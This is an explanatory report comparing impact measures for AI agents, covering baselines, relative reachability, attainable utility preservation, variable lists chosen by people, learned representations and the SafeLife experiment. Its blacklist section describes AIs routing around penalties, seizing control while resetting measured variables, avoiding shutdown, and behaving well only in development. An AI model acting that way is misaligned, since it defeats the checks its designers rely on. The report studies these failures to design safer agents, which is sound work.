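# Measuring an AI agent's impact: variables chosen by people or variables learned by the agent

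## Why a measure of impact needs a choice of variables

An impact measure is a number for how much an artificial intelligence (AI) agent changes the world, compared with what would have happened if it had done something else or nothing. AI safety researchers want to subtract this number from the agent's reward to discourage large changes that nobody asked for. Their standard example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase in its path. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that the robot will probably knock the vase over if it is rewarded only for moving the box. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent caused that was not part of its stated goal.

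The designers could penalize the robot for breaking vases, but it might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. The designers therefore want a general penalty on "change to the environment".

We can't say how much a robot changed by breaking a vase until we choose which variables to record. The vase is now perhaps forty shards, water has spread over the floor, and the air in the room has moved. An inventory of the household's belongings shows one loss, a floor plan that records only furniture shows no change, and a record of every speck of dust shows thousands of changes, most of which have nothing to do with the vase. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is either a constant part of the room or a constantly changing one, depending on how one represents the room. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues,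 2017) raised the same worry about the earliest proposals for impact measures, because their scores probably depend on which variables describe the world and on how one measures distance between its states.

A variable here is a feature of the world that can take different values, such as whether a vase is intact. Every impact measure needs a description of the world. People can list the variables for that description beforehand, or the agent can use internal variables it has learned.

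### Goal minus penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the general form:

U = u − μR

Here u scores the agent's success at its task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ is the weight on that penalty. They want u to have an upper limit that is not too hard to approach, and R to have no upper limit. Otherwise the agent could accept a huge penalty for an even larger gain in u.

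The weight must also allow intended changes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the vase with an omelette. A robot can walk around a vase and lose only a few seconds, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is greater than the value of the seconds saved, and the penalty for breaking the eggs is less than the value of the omelette. Finding that weight is a separate problem, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system recalibrates as it runs. Because the weight only multiplies R, it cannot correct an R that measures the wrong thing.

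Krakovna and colleagues split R into two design choices. One is the baseline, which is the course of events to compare the agent's behaviour with. The other is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline state into a number.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. This baseline fails as soon as anything else in the world changes. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent with this baseline can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be reached again once the sushi is eaten. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. They imagine the start signal passing through a wire in an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, which gives that world a definite probability.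 This baseline removes the incentive to take the sushi off the belt, but it can create an incentive for the agent to undo its own work. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to return the world to the baseline.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) addresses this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is then penalized for the rescue only once and gains nothing by undoing it. Comparing only the immediate results misses delayed effects, because a vase that the agent has just placed on a conveyor belt is still whole, even if it will later fall and break. Simulating both branches forward and comparing the results captures these effects.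 Doing nothing can also be harmful. In a car on a winding road, it leads to a crash, so spilling coffee adds no penalty when measured against that baseline.

According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), no-action baselines remain the usual choice. Such a baseline gives two courses of events to compare, but not a way to measure how far apart they are. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) defines an action's effect as the difference between two distributions over future events, positive for events the action makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. This definition doesn't need a particular reward, but it does need a set of states from which to build the events. For software agents, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has the parties to a contract designate which external components count,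 such as ledgers, databases and messages to third parties. Sending an email can then be a side effect, but the agent's internal reasoning is not.

### Why physics does not settle it

Everything an agent does or omits physically affects all possible futures, and the differences compound with time. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of the whole approach, and it is an obstacle to measuring everything, down to the particles, instead of choosing variables. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on the idea, gives the example of a twitching thumb, whose moving atoms send out gravitational ripples that will eventually exert a minute force on atoms across the galaxy.

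Suppose R counts the particles an action affects. Every action affects all the particles it could ever reach, so R takes the same maximum value, R_max, for every action. The agent picks the action with the highest u − μR_max. Since μR_max is constant, this is the action with the highest u, so the agent behaves as if it had no penalty.

Let X be the event that the AI turns on and ¬X the event that it does not. Any fully detailed world w contains either X or ¬X, so at least one of the probabilities P(w|X) and P(w|¬X) is zero. The possible futures with the AI therefore share no member with the possible futures without it, and a measure of their overlap is zero whether the AI makes tea or takes over the planet.

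Measuring how far particles move, instead of counting how many are affected, helps less than one would expect. Let R be the total distance between where atoms end up and where they would have been. The robot that walks carefully round the vase still stirs the air. Weather is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences soon grow into large ones, so before long the atmosphere is in a different arrangement whichever way the robot went. Arbital points out that if all the air molecules are going to move anyway, a hurricane caused on purpose adds little to R. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe the resulting problem for the designer in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. If the weight on the impact penalty is heavy, the agent does nothing, but a weight light enough to let it move also allows harmful effects along with the chaotic ones.

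This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction. An agent with a crude model of its surroundings may predict few consequences of its actions and look suitably cautious in training. Once its model connects everything to everything else, it may no longer distinguish small actions from large ones.

Armstrong and Levinstein say that people want "no important impact". They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of that, votes for Alice, who wins by that one vote. The effect is large, yet they would not call the breakfast high-impact, since any number of small things could have swung such an election. They suggest asking what one could have predicted beforehand from knowing that the AI was on. This deals with some of the chaos, but someone still has to specify what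 to predict, and "who wins the election" is a variable that somebody has picked out from a great many arrangements of atoms.

### From particles to features

Between the particles and the word "vase" lie several levels of description. Each is a function of the one before it:

1. Microstates are complete physical configurations, down to the last particle.
2. Observations are what the agent's sensors register, such as the pixels of a camera image. Many microstates produce the same image.
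3. Coarse-grained states are groups of observations that count as one state. Every image of a whole vase with the robot at the door can go into a single group, whatever the light.
4. Features are separate variables that together pick out a coarse-grained state, for instance "vase intact: yes or no" and "position of the robot".

Each step can discard detail. If the steps discard none, every act scores alike, for the reasons above. If they discard so much that a single group holds every possible observation, nothing the robot does can move the world out of that group, and every act scores zero. A usable measure keeps an intermediate amount of detail, so that walking past the vase and breaking it count as different amounts of change.

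People can write the features down, or a machine-learning system can learn them from data. In the second case, the result is a learned representation, which consists of the internal variables the system uses to describe or predict its surroundings. A simple way to get one is an autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from that list. Training adjusts both networks to shrink the difference between the original and the copy. Because the list is much shorter than the image, the networks can rebuild the image well only by exploiting regularities in the images. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a well-known case in which Ha and Schmidhuber compressed video frames of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 numbers each. Nobody chose what each number should stand for, and a given number may not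 correspond to anything that has a name.

Many agents carry such a representation inside a world model, the part that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, warns against confusing the learned variables with the state of the world. The agent computes these variables from its past observations and actions, and they need not match the real state one for one. Some systems skip the rebuilding step and learn only to predict their own future codes. An encoder trained only for that aim can output the same constant for every input, which makes its next output perfectly predictable but contains no information.

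Zhu counts a representation as adequate if an agent using it can do as well at its task as one with access to the full history. If a robot's reward depends only on the box, a representation could pass this test without a variable for the vase's condition. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly observes that a robot's learned state may hold exactly what training requires and drop the variables a person would use to judge whether a prediction is plausible.

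### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The two best-known deviation measures compare what the agent could still do from each state, instead of comparing the states directly. Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability. Let Reach(x; y) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that any behaviour can achieve, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y and γ is a number no greater than 1. When γ equals 1 this is just the best available chance of ever getting to y, and a smaller γ gives less credit for slow routes. An older kind of measure asked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. Relative reachability looks at all the states:

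RR(s; s′) = (1/n) Σₓ max( Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0 )

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all n states x. The formula measures how much harder, on average, the agent has made it to reach the states that were open to it under the baseline.

A toy example of a room with a robot and a vase shows how the choice of variables enters the measure. The robot can stand in either of two places and move freely between them. The vase starts whole, and the robot can break it, but nobody can mend it or move the pieces. With γ set to 1, we score the moment after the vase breaks against a baseline in which it is still whole.

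| What the description records | Number of states | Reachable under the baseline | Reachable after the break | RR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's place only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot's place; vase whole or broken | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Robot's place; vase whole or in one of nine patterns of shards | 20 | 20 | 2 | 0.9 |

The event and the formula are the same in each row, so the last score is higher only because the description distinguishes more ways of being broken. People value access to some states far more than to others, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently and learning the weights from human feedback. They also point out that the exact calculation, which covers every pair of states, is feasible only in very small worlds. A practical version would use a representative selection of states, which someone or something would also have to choose.

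Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies m auxiliary goals, each in the form of a reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could collect on goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty, in its averaged form, is:

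Penalty(s, a) = (1/m) Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The penalty measures how much an action, compared with waiting, changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times the penalty, where λ plays the same role as μ. The reasoning is that spilled paint obstructs every objective that involves a clean floor, and the objective the designers should have written down is quite likely one of them. Both gains and losses in ability increase the penalty. Turner and colleagues want it to apply when an agent avoids being shut down, because the agent is then more able to pursue goals than it would be if it were off.

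Relative reachability is roughly the special case of attainable utility preservation (AUP) with one auxiliary goal per state and a penalty only for losses. AUP's auxiliary goals can be random or come from a learned representation. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) let an agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder to compress its observations into a single number. Using that number as the only auxiliary reward reduced side effects in most of their tests. A reward function still needs some description of the world as its input, and whether AUP nevertheless avoids the choice of variables is disputed.

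### Causes are relative to variables too

A side effect is something the agent caused, and identifying causes also requires a choice of variables. The usual formal tool is a structural causal model, a list of variables with equations that determine the value of one variable from the values of others. In an example from *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011), a forest burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. To find out what would have happened without the match, one sets that variable to "no" and recomputes the rest. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the world determines which equations are correct once the variables are chosen, but that the choice of variables is partly subjective and can change which events count as causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Both throws count as causes if the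 model has variables only for the throws and the shattering, but only Suzy's does if variables for whose rock hits are added. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows that an even smaller change can reverse a verdict, using a model of a canal lock in Utrecht that opens for migrating fish. The power fails, and the watching public misses the fish, but the operator does not. Under the original version of the standard definition of causation, the public's lapse counts as a cause of the lock's failure. It no longer counts once the model includes the variable "both alerts failed", although that variable only combines two already there. A later version of the definition gives the same verdict for both models, so better definitions can remove some of this dependence on the choice of variables, but no definition can establish whether the robot broke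 the vase if the model has no variable for the vase.

### Four views

Researchers disagree about where the variables should come from. Armstrong and Levinstein would have people choose them, with enough number and variety that an agent could not have a large impact without changing some of them. Others would use the representation the agent has already learned, because it may cover things that nobody thought to list. A third view is that a good measure gives the same score under any reasonable description, so the choice of variables doesn't matter. Arbital's article disagrees with this view, holding that deciding which variables matter is itself "value-laden", so whoever decides has already put human values into the measure.

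## The case for variables chosen by people

Armstrong and Levinstein propose that people write a very long list of features of the world. The AI would be penalized if switching it on made any combination of values on that list much more or less likely. They call this "twenty billion questions", after the parlor game twenty questions. Armstrong (2012) sketched an earlier version in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, with a list that included the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city and ticket prices for traveling circuses.

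Somebody has to choose the variables, because size is a poor guide to which ones matter. Tracking only large objects, such as animals, mountains and planets, would be less work, but *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an argument against it. Suppose an AI works out that its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, and that this will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human being is a trivial change compared with that amount of displaced mass.

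### From a list to a score

The proposal compares X, in which the AI switches on, with ¬X, in which the unstable gas blocks the start signal and the AI stays off. The designers want to use their AI, so they would make X almost certain. The comparison still works, because the probability of rain given ¬X is the same whether the chance of ¬X is one in ten or one in a billion.

Armstrong and Levinstein would also keep the AI in a sealed box, to hide whether it is running rather than to stop it from acting. People outside the box then behave the same way in both cases, so any visible difference between X and ¬X has to come from the AI's decisions.

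Now take a complete possible world w, with every particle in its place. Its world vector, V_w, is the list of values that the chosen variables have in w. Armstrong and Levinstein's sample variables are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A continuous quantity such as air pressure needs bins, so that two almost identical readings count as the same value. Two worlds are equivalent if their world vectors match:

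v ≅ w if and only if V_v = V_w

This relation sorts all possible worlds into groups (equivalence classes), which Armstrong and Levinstein call cells. If no variable on the list depends on a particular vase, a world where the vase is whole can be in the same cell as one where it is broken.

A fully detailed world is possible under only one of the two events, but a cell can contain worlds with a running AI and worlds with an idle one, so it can have a positive probability under both. The penalty is:

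R = max_w | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

For each cell, the AI estimates how likely the world is to end up in that cell if the AI is on and if it is off. R is the largest gap between the two estimates across all cells. An AI would score zero if the two estimates were the same for every cell.

The AI has to estimate the two probabilities before subtracting them. Armstrong's 2012 post explains why with an AI that suspects switching on will move a hurricane through the chaos of the weather, but has no idea where. The AI knows that the two worlds will differ a great deal, but its probability for a hurricane in any given place is the same under X as under ¬X, so the hurricane adds nothing to R. In a simple model from a commenter on the post, a hurricane occurs when an odd number of a million small events happen, and one of those events is a fair coin toss. Changing any of the other events changes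 whether the hurricane occurs, but its probability stays at 50%. Armstrong and Levinstein count the exclusion of such effects as an advantage, because it helps to separate the small accidental effects of an AI from the large deliberate ones.

Other commenters answered that some large effects are easy to foresee. People might ask an AI whether a certain computer program ever halts, and the AI might realize that its answer will settle a theorem, which will lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Armstrong and Levinstein have a way to let such an answer through. They call the AI's message O and compare only worlds in which that same message came out:

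R = max_w | P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O) |

For this to make sense, O must be possible when the AI is off, so a second system sends a random message in that case. The AI then receives no penalty for the consequences of its message, but it is still penalized for anything else it does. They warn that the message itself may be very dangerous.

### Breadth instead of precision

The proposal's main attraction is that the variables can be crude. When designers write a goal for an AI, a small mistake in a definition can be disastrous, because the AI will pursue what they wrote and not what they meant. The variables here are not goals, so they only have to be numerous and varied enough that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein think this would take millions of variables, if not billions, and writing them down would be an enormous job.

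The definition of a variable can be loose. For the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, for example, the designers could specify the signal on a particular wire instead of explaining to the AI what a stock exchange is. In a world without a stock exchange, that wire might carry noise or nothing. This does no harm, because the variable still groups worlds with the same signal, whether the AI is on or off. However, the AI's model of the world must contain something that corresponds to the wire.

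Nobody has to measure the variables either. The AI calculates R from its own predictions, so the list can include the brightness of a polar night without anyone placing a light meter there. But the penalty then depends on how the AI makes its predictions. Armstrong and Levinstein worry about an AI that modifies itself and changes its probability estimates. If the designers defined R carelessly, even a change in how the AI processes its inputs could change what R measures.

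The list has to leave out some variables that are too directly connected with X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption. If the list included "the AI's computer is drawing power", the answer would always be yes under X and no under ¬X, so no cell would be possible under both events. The coarse-graining would then have the same defect as the full description of every particle, because even a harmless AI would make every cell it could lead to more likely. The list can include the whole county's electricity consumption if the AI's share is too small to stand out from ordinary variation.

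The list also has to detect an AI's impact early, because an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set the variables to any values it liked, including the values they would have had without it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore say that the purpose is to catch the AI before it starts making sweeping changes. This requires variables with early enough dates. A list that contained only year-end prices would miss an AI that seized the exchange in March and returned everything to normal by December.

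The second part of the defense is to give the AI a modest goal. In Armstrong's 2012 version, the AI gets credit for each paperclip up to a thousand and nothing for any more. A factory can make a thousand paperclips, so taking over the world would gain the AI very little, perhaps a slightly higher chance of having reached the full thousand, and even a small penalty could outweigh that. One commenter pointed out that if the goal is worth between 0 and 1, and the AI can always do nothing at no penalty, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designers then need a list of variables and a formula that reliably give a takeover a penalty of at least 1.

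### Twenty coins

The printed formula for R can fail to do this even when the list covers exactly the right things. The following calculation is original to this report.

Suppose the list has 20 variables that, without the AI, behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. The AI gains control of ten of them and fixes each at heads, while the other ten stay random. This is a very large impact, since the AI now controls half the list.

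Twenty coins have 2²⁰ possible combinations, or 1,048,576, and each combination is a cell. Without the AI, every cell has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. With the AI, only the cells that have heads in all ten fixed places are still possible. There are 2¹⁰ of these, or 1,024, and each has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. The largest gap for any cell is therefore:

R = 2⁻¹⁰ − 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.001

The score is tiny because R looks at one cell at a time, and every cell is improbable with or without the AI. Total variation distance, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, adds up the gaps over all the cells and halves the result:

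TV = ½ Σ | P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X) | = 1 − 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.999

It also equals the largest gap, for any group of cells, between the probability with the AI and the probability without it. Here that group is all the cells where those ten coins show heads. That outcome is certain with the AI and has a 1 in 1,024 chance without it.

If the goal is worth between 0 and 1 and the weight μ is 1, the AI would fix the ten coins for any gain above 0.001 under the printed formula, but only for a gain above 0.999 under total variation.

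Adding variables to the list makes this worse. R can never be larger than the probability of the most likely cell, and adding an unpredictable variable that the AI doesn't affect makes every cell less likely. With 20 more coins that the AI doesn't touch, R falls to about one in a billion, while total variation stays at 0.999. Armstrong and Levinstein want billions of variables, many of them as unpredictable as the weather, so an AI could do a great deal before any single cell became noticeably more probable.

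A larger μ would raise the penalty again, but the right μ would depend on how many unpredictable variables the AI happened to leave alone. Finding μ by trial is also unsafe. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it gradually. They warn that after a million uneventful steps, the next step could take μ past the useful range and into the dangerous range.

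The choice of distance therefore matters as much as the list. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, but they don't specify any. The 2012 post used a better distance for this example. It added up the gaps over all the cells, which gives twice the total variation, or about 1.998 for the ten fixed coins.

Total variation has the opposite weakness on a long list. Suppose the AI raises the chance of heads from 50% to 51% for each of a million coins. The expected number of heads rises from 500,000 to 510,000, and chance alone typically moves that number by only about 500. Anyone who saw all the results could tell almost for certain whether the AI had been on, so total variation is very close to 1. An AI that nudged everything very slightly would be penalized almost as much as one that took over completely.

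Naiff and Goel restate the proposal with the maximum taken over variables instead of cells. They write φᵢ(s) for the value of variable i in state s, and suggest as one possible score the expected size of the largest difference from the baseline state s_b:

D = E[ maxᵢ | φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s_b) | ]

This subtracts first and averages afterwards, which is the order Armstrong warns against with the hurricane example. If the 20 coins land independently in the actual and baseline worlds, at least one will almost certainly differ, so an AI that does nothing scores nearly 1. The score also depends on the units, since a stock index can move by hundreds of points while Io's rotation hardly changes.

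Comparing the probabilities of each variable separately and taking the largest change avoids both problems. The table compares this third measure with R and total variation for 20 coins.

| What the AI does | R (largest gap for one cell) | Total variation | Largest change in one coin's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixes one coin | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixes ten coins | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
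| Fixes all twenty | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.5 |
| Makes all twenty land the same way, heads or tails at random | 0.5 | nearly 1 | 0 |

The third measure detects any single coin that the AI fixes, however long the list is, but it doesn't distinguish one fixed coin from twenty. It also misses the last case, because each coin on its own still has an even chance of heads. It could likewise fail to penalize an AI that made every stock market in the world rise and fall together.

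### The blacklist objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic objection in Arbital's article on low impact. He objects to the idea of training an AI on a list of bad effects and important variables, though he does not name Armstrong and Levinstein's paper. Such a list is a blacklist, which forbids only what is on it, so an AI that acquires an ability nobody thought of when writing the list would be allowed to use it. A whitelist would rule this out because it permits only what is on it.

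Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains the reasoning with a story. Programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They penalize the other prohibited drugs, and it begins to research a new one. When they penalize all forcible drugging by the AI, it plans to pay humans to drug people instead. Each penalty rules out the plan the AI ranks highest, and the next-best plan tends to be a similar one that the penalty just fails to cover.

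A complete list is possible in a small enough world. If programmers want to keep an AI out of the center square in tic-tac-toe, they can check every other square and confirm that none is a substitute. But nobody can check every chemical or trick that could substitute for heroin. The list may also look adequate for a long time. Arbital's *Context disaster* describes cases in which an AI behaves well during development but not once it is smarter or free to act in the real world. Replacing the written list with examples for the AI to learn from would not be enough either. A comment under Arbital's low-impact article explains that the AI may fail to learn the whole category of things to avoid.

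Armstrong and Levinstein wrote before that article appeared, but their paper contains a reply. They point out that the AI must satisfy all the constraints at once and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. They therefore expect each added variable to make it much harder for the AI to find a harmful plan that people have overlooked.

A broad list of variables is a good reply to the heroin story, in which the programmers had to foresee each kind of harm and the AI had to get around only a few penalties at a time. With a broad list, nobody needs to have thought of drugs. An AI that set out to drug a whole population would need factories, raw materials, electricity and transport, and it would have to obtain them without noticeably affecting prices, power consumption, road traffic or the chemistry of rivers.

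However, the reply works only if the AI receives a non-negligible penalty for breaking one constraint. In the coin example, the AI broke ten of the twenty constraints and its penalty was 0.001. Armstrong and Levinstein cite the exponential number of cells as a reason for confidence, but that number also makes each cell so improbable and R, as printed, so small. Their argument therefore needs a different distance measure from the one in their formula.

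The list also needs variables that dangerous plans would disturb. A billion prices that always move together constrain an AI little more than a single price does, and a plan that affects nothing on the list incurs no penalty, however long the list is. Armstrong conceded in 2012 that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while leaving GDP and the other quantities almost unchanged, but thought it more plausible that the AI would leave its measurements of them unchanged. The hope was that a longer and more varied list would make such a takeover too risky for an AI with only a thousand paperclips to gain.

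So the reply weakens the objection without removing it. A long and varied list of variables should be good at catching plans that need a lot of land, energy or money early on. It offers less protection against plans that leave very few physical traces at first, such as the AI copying itself onto other computers or persuading a handful of people. The objection is about new abilities, and these are the plans that a new ability is most likely to make possible.

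A whitelist could close part of this gap. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that an AI learn narrow concepts from approved examples and prefer plans that resemble plans people have approved before. An AI that has seen five burritos should make a sixth in roughly the same way, with ingredients from a shop, rather than build one with nanomachines. The article applies this to a low-impact AI that has to paint cars pink and finds a loophole in its impact measure, so that its best plan is to take stars apart and turn all the matter within reach into pink cars. No approved plan for painting a car includes taking stars apart, so the AI would leave that step out or ask the user first. The article adds that a powerful enough AI might find loopholes in the definition of "conservative" too.

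## The case for the agent's own learned representation

Any list of variables that people write, however long, will omit some things an agent might disturb. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room. Its designers did not think to penalize kicking credit cards, and a list of stock prices and road traffic would not cover the card either.

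The agent may already have a variable for the card. To cross the room, a robot needs a model that predicts what its camera will show next, and the card appears in those images. A model trained on enough of them may represent the card without anyone naming it. The designers could then penalize the robot for changes in its own internal variables, whatever they represent.

This would also partly answer the blacklist objection. A written list stays the same when an AI gains a new ability, but the AI has to model what the ability does before it can plan with it. If the penalty covers everything in the model, it covers the new consequences too. The weakness is that a model can be good enough for the robot's task without tracking where the card went.

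### Planning with a learned vocabulary

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, discuss the danger and potential benefits of learned variables. They work on symbolic planning, which describes the world as a set of true facts, such as "the robot is in the hall". Each action adds some facts and deletes others, and a fact that can change in this way is called a fluent. The planner looks for a sequence of actions that makes every fact in the goal true.

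People have usually written the model and the goal together, so the goal tends to mention everything in the model that they care about. Klassen and colleagues argue that learned models will make incomplete goals more common. Someone who builds a model by hand has to think about what happens when a robot drives into a vase, but someone who receives a finished model may never think about it. They can't put the vase in the goal if they don't know that the model has a fluent (a state variable) for it. They may also misread a learned term, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". Untrained users may expect the planner to fill in common sense, such as not injuring people. Klassen and colleagues also list two problems with the model itself, which may have no fluent for the side effect or may wrongly predict that the side effect cannot happen.

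A learned model with a large vocabulary can also expose side effects that nobody named. If it has a fluent for the vase, the planner can detect that a plan changes this fluent, even when the goal mentions only a box. The simplest way to use this is to count the changed facts. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define the count precisely. Let I be the facts that are true at the start, E the facts that are true at the end, and G the facts in the goal. The number of side effects is:

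|E \ (I ∪ G)| + |I \ E|

The first term counts facts that became true but were not in the goal, and the second counts facts that stopped being true. The planner chooses a plan with the lowest total among those that achieve the goal.

Suppose a robot has to bring a box from the hall to the kitchen, and the goal is "box in kitchen". At the start, "box in hall", "robot in hall" and "vase whole" are true. On the direct route the robot breaks the vase, so two unrequested facts become true ("robot in kitchen" and "vase broken") and all three original facts become false, for a total of 5 changes. If the robot goes round the vase, the total is 3. The planner therefore takes the longer route, although the goal doesn't mention the vase.

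All 3 changes counted for the careful route are harmless, such as the box no longer being in the hall. The count weights every fact equally, so a model with ten fluents for the vase's condition would give the vase more weight than a model with one. It also compares the end state with the starting state. This causes no problems in classical planning, which assumes that only the agent's actions change anything, but elsewhere it would bring back the problem of the sushi on the conveyor belt.

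In one of the test domains in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. The truck can clean up to three squares on its way to a factory. With equal weights, cleaning any square lowers the count of oily squares by one, even if no animal would ever go there. Klassen and colleagues therefore also tried counting the goals that a plan puts out of the animals' reach, such as a beaver getting to a tree. In their example, the direct route blocks all three goals, while a route with well-chosen cleaning blocks only one. But people had to write the list of the animals' possible goals that the planner used.

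People also wrote the models for these experiments, including the fluents for oil. The results show that a planner can avoid unnamed side effects if its vocabulary is rich enough, but they don't show that a learned vocabulary would be rich enough. Klassen and colleagues accept this and ask researchers to build systems that learn more of an action's effects than a particular objective requires. Otherwise, they warn, safety methods will be inadequate when applied to learned representations.

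A more recent experiment gives some indirect evidence on how complete such models are. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five large language models could turn written descriptions of situations into formal models with players, states, actions and probabilities. For nine simple games, the researchers compared the generated models with ones they had written themselves. Of 135 generated models, 134 were valid and ran properly, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The usual error was extra structure. In one bidding game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the instructions had ruled out and produced a model with 101 states. In open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five language models mostly left things out, and the formal models they produced contained only 21% to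 38% of the expected features.

Either error would distort an impact score, because the agent computes reachability and reversibility on its model. Extra states change the average in relative reachability, as the patterns of shards did in the vase example, and the agent cannot measure a plan's effect on a person whom the model omits. Llama 3.3 produced a model with 8 states from a description that named India, and one with 16 states when the same description named the United States instead. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since there is often more than one reasonable way to formalize a situation. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how much the differences would change a plan. These models also came from text, and an agent that learns from its own observations might leave out different things.

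### The SafeLife experiment

The main experiment with a learned variable in an impact measure is still the one Turner and colleagues ran in 2020. Their agents were small by today's standards, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but few later experiments have tested the idea as directly.

"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" tested attainable utility preservation (AUP) in SafeLife, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life. AUP had previously worked in toy worlds with a few dozen states, while SafeLife levels have billions. Each cell in a large grid is alive or dead, and whether it changes depends on how many of its neighbors are alive. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Cells directly around the agent are frozen, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

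The agent received points for a task such as building gray cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The levels also contained green cells, which had no effect on its points. Training took five million steps in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained the autoencoder on shrunken images of what it observed.
2. They treated the single number that the encoder gave for each image as a reward. For the next million steps, they trained a value network to estimate how much of this reward the agent could collect in future after each possible action.
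3. They froze the value network and trained a new agent for the remaining 3.9 million steps. It received the points from the game minus AUP's penalty, calculated from the network's estimates.

The weight on the penalty rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during the third stage. If the weight had been high from the start, the agent would have learned to stand still before it learned the task.

At the end of each episode, the researchers compared the green cells with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. The side effect score was roughly the smallest total distance the cells would have to move to turn one arrangement into the other. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

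They also trained an agent with no penalty and two control agents. For the first control, they skipped the autoencoder and used a random weighted sum of the pixels as the auxiliary reward. The second, called "Naive", was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives AUP's side effects as a percentage of those caused by the agent with no penalty.

| Task | AUP: side effects | AUP: reward, compared with no penalty | Random weighted sum | Naive |
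|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy (build gray cells) | 27.8% | Higher | Slightly fewer side effects than with no penalty | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| prune-still-easy (remove red cells) | About 75% | About the same | No improvement | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| append-still (build, with more green cells present) | 63% | Lower | Slightly worse than AUP on both counts | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
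| append-spawn (build, while new yellow cells appear at random) | 39% | 111% | 48% fewer side effects than with no penalty; same reward as AUP | Usually no reward at all |

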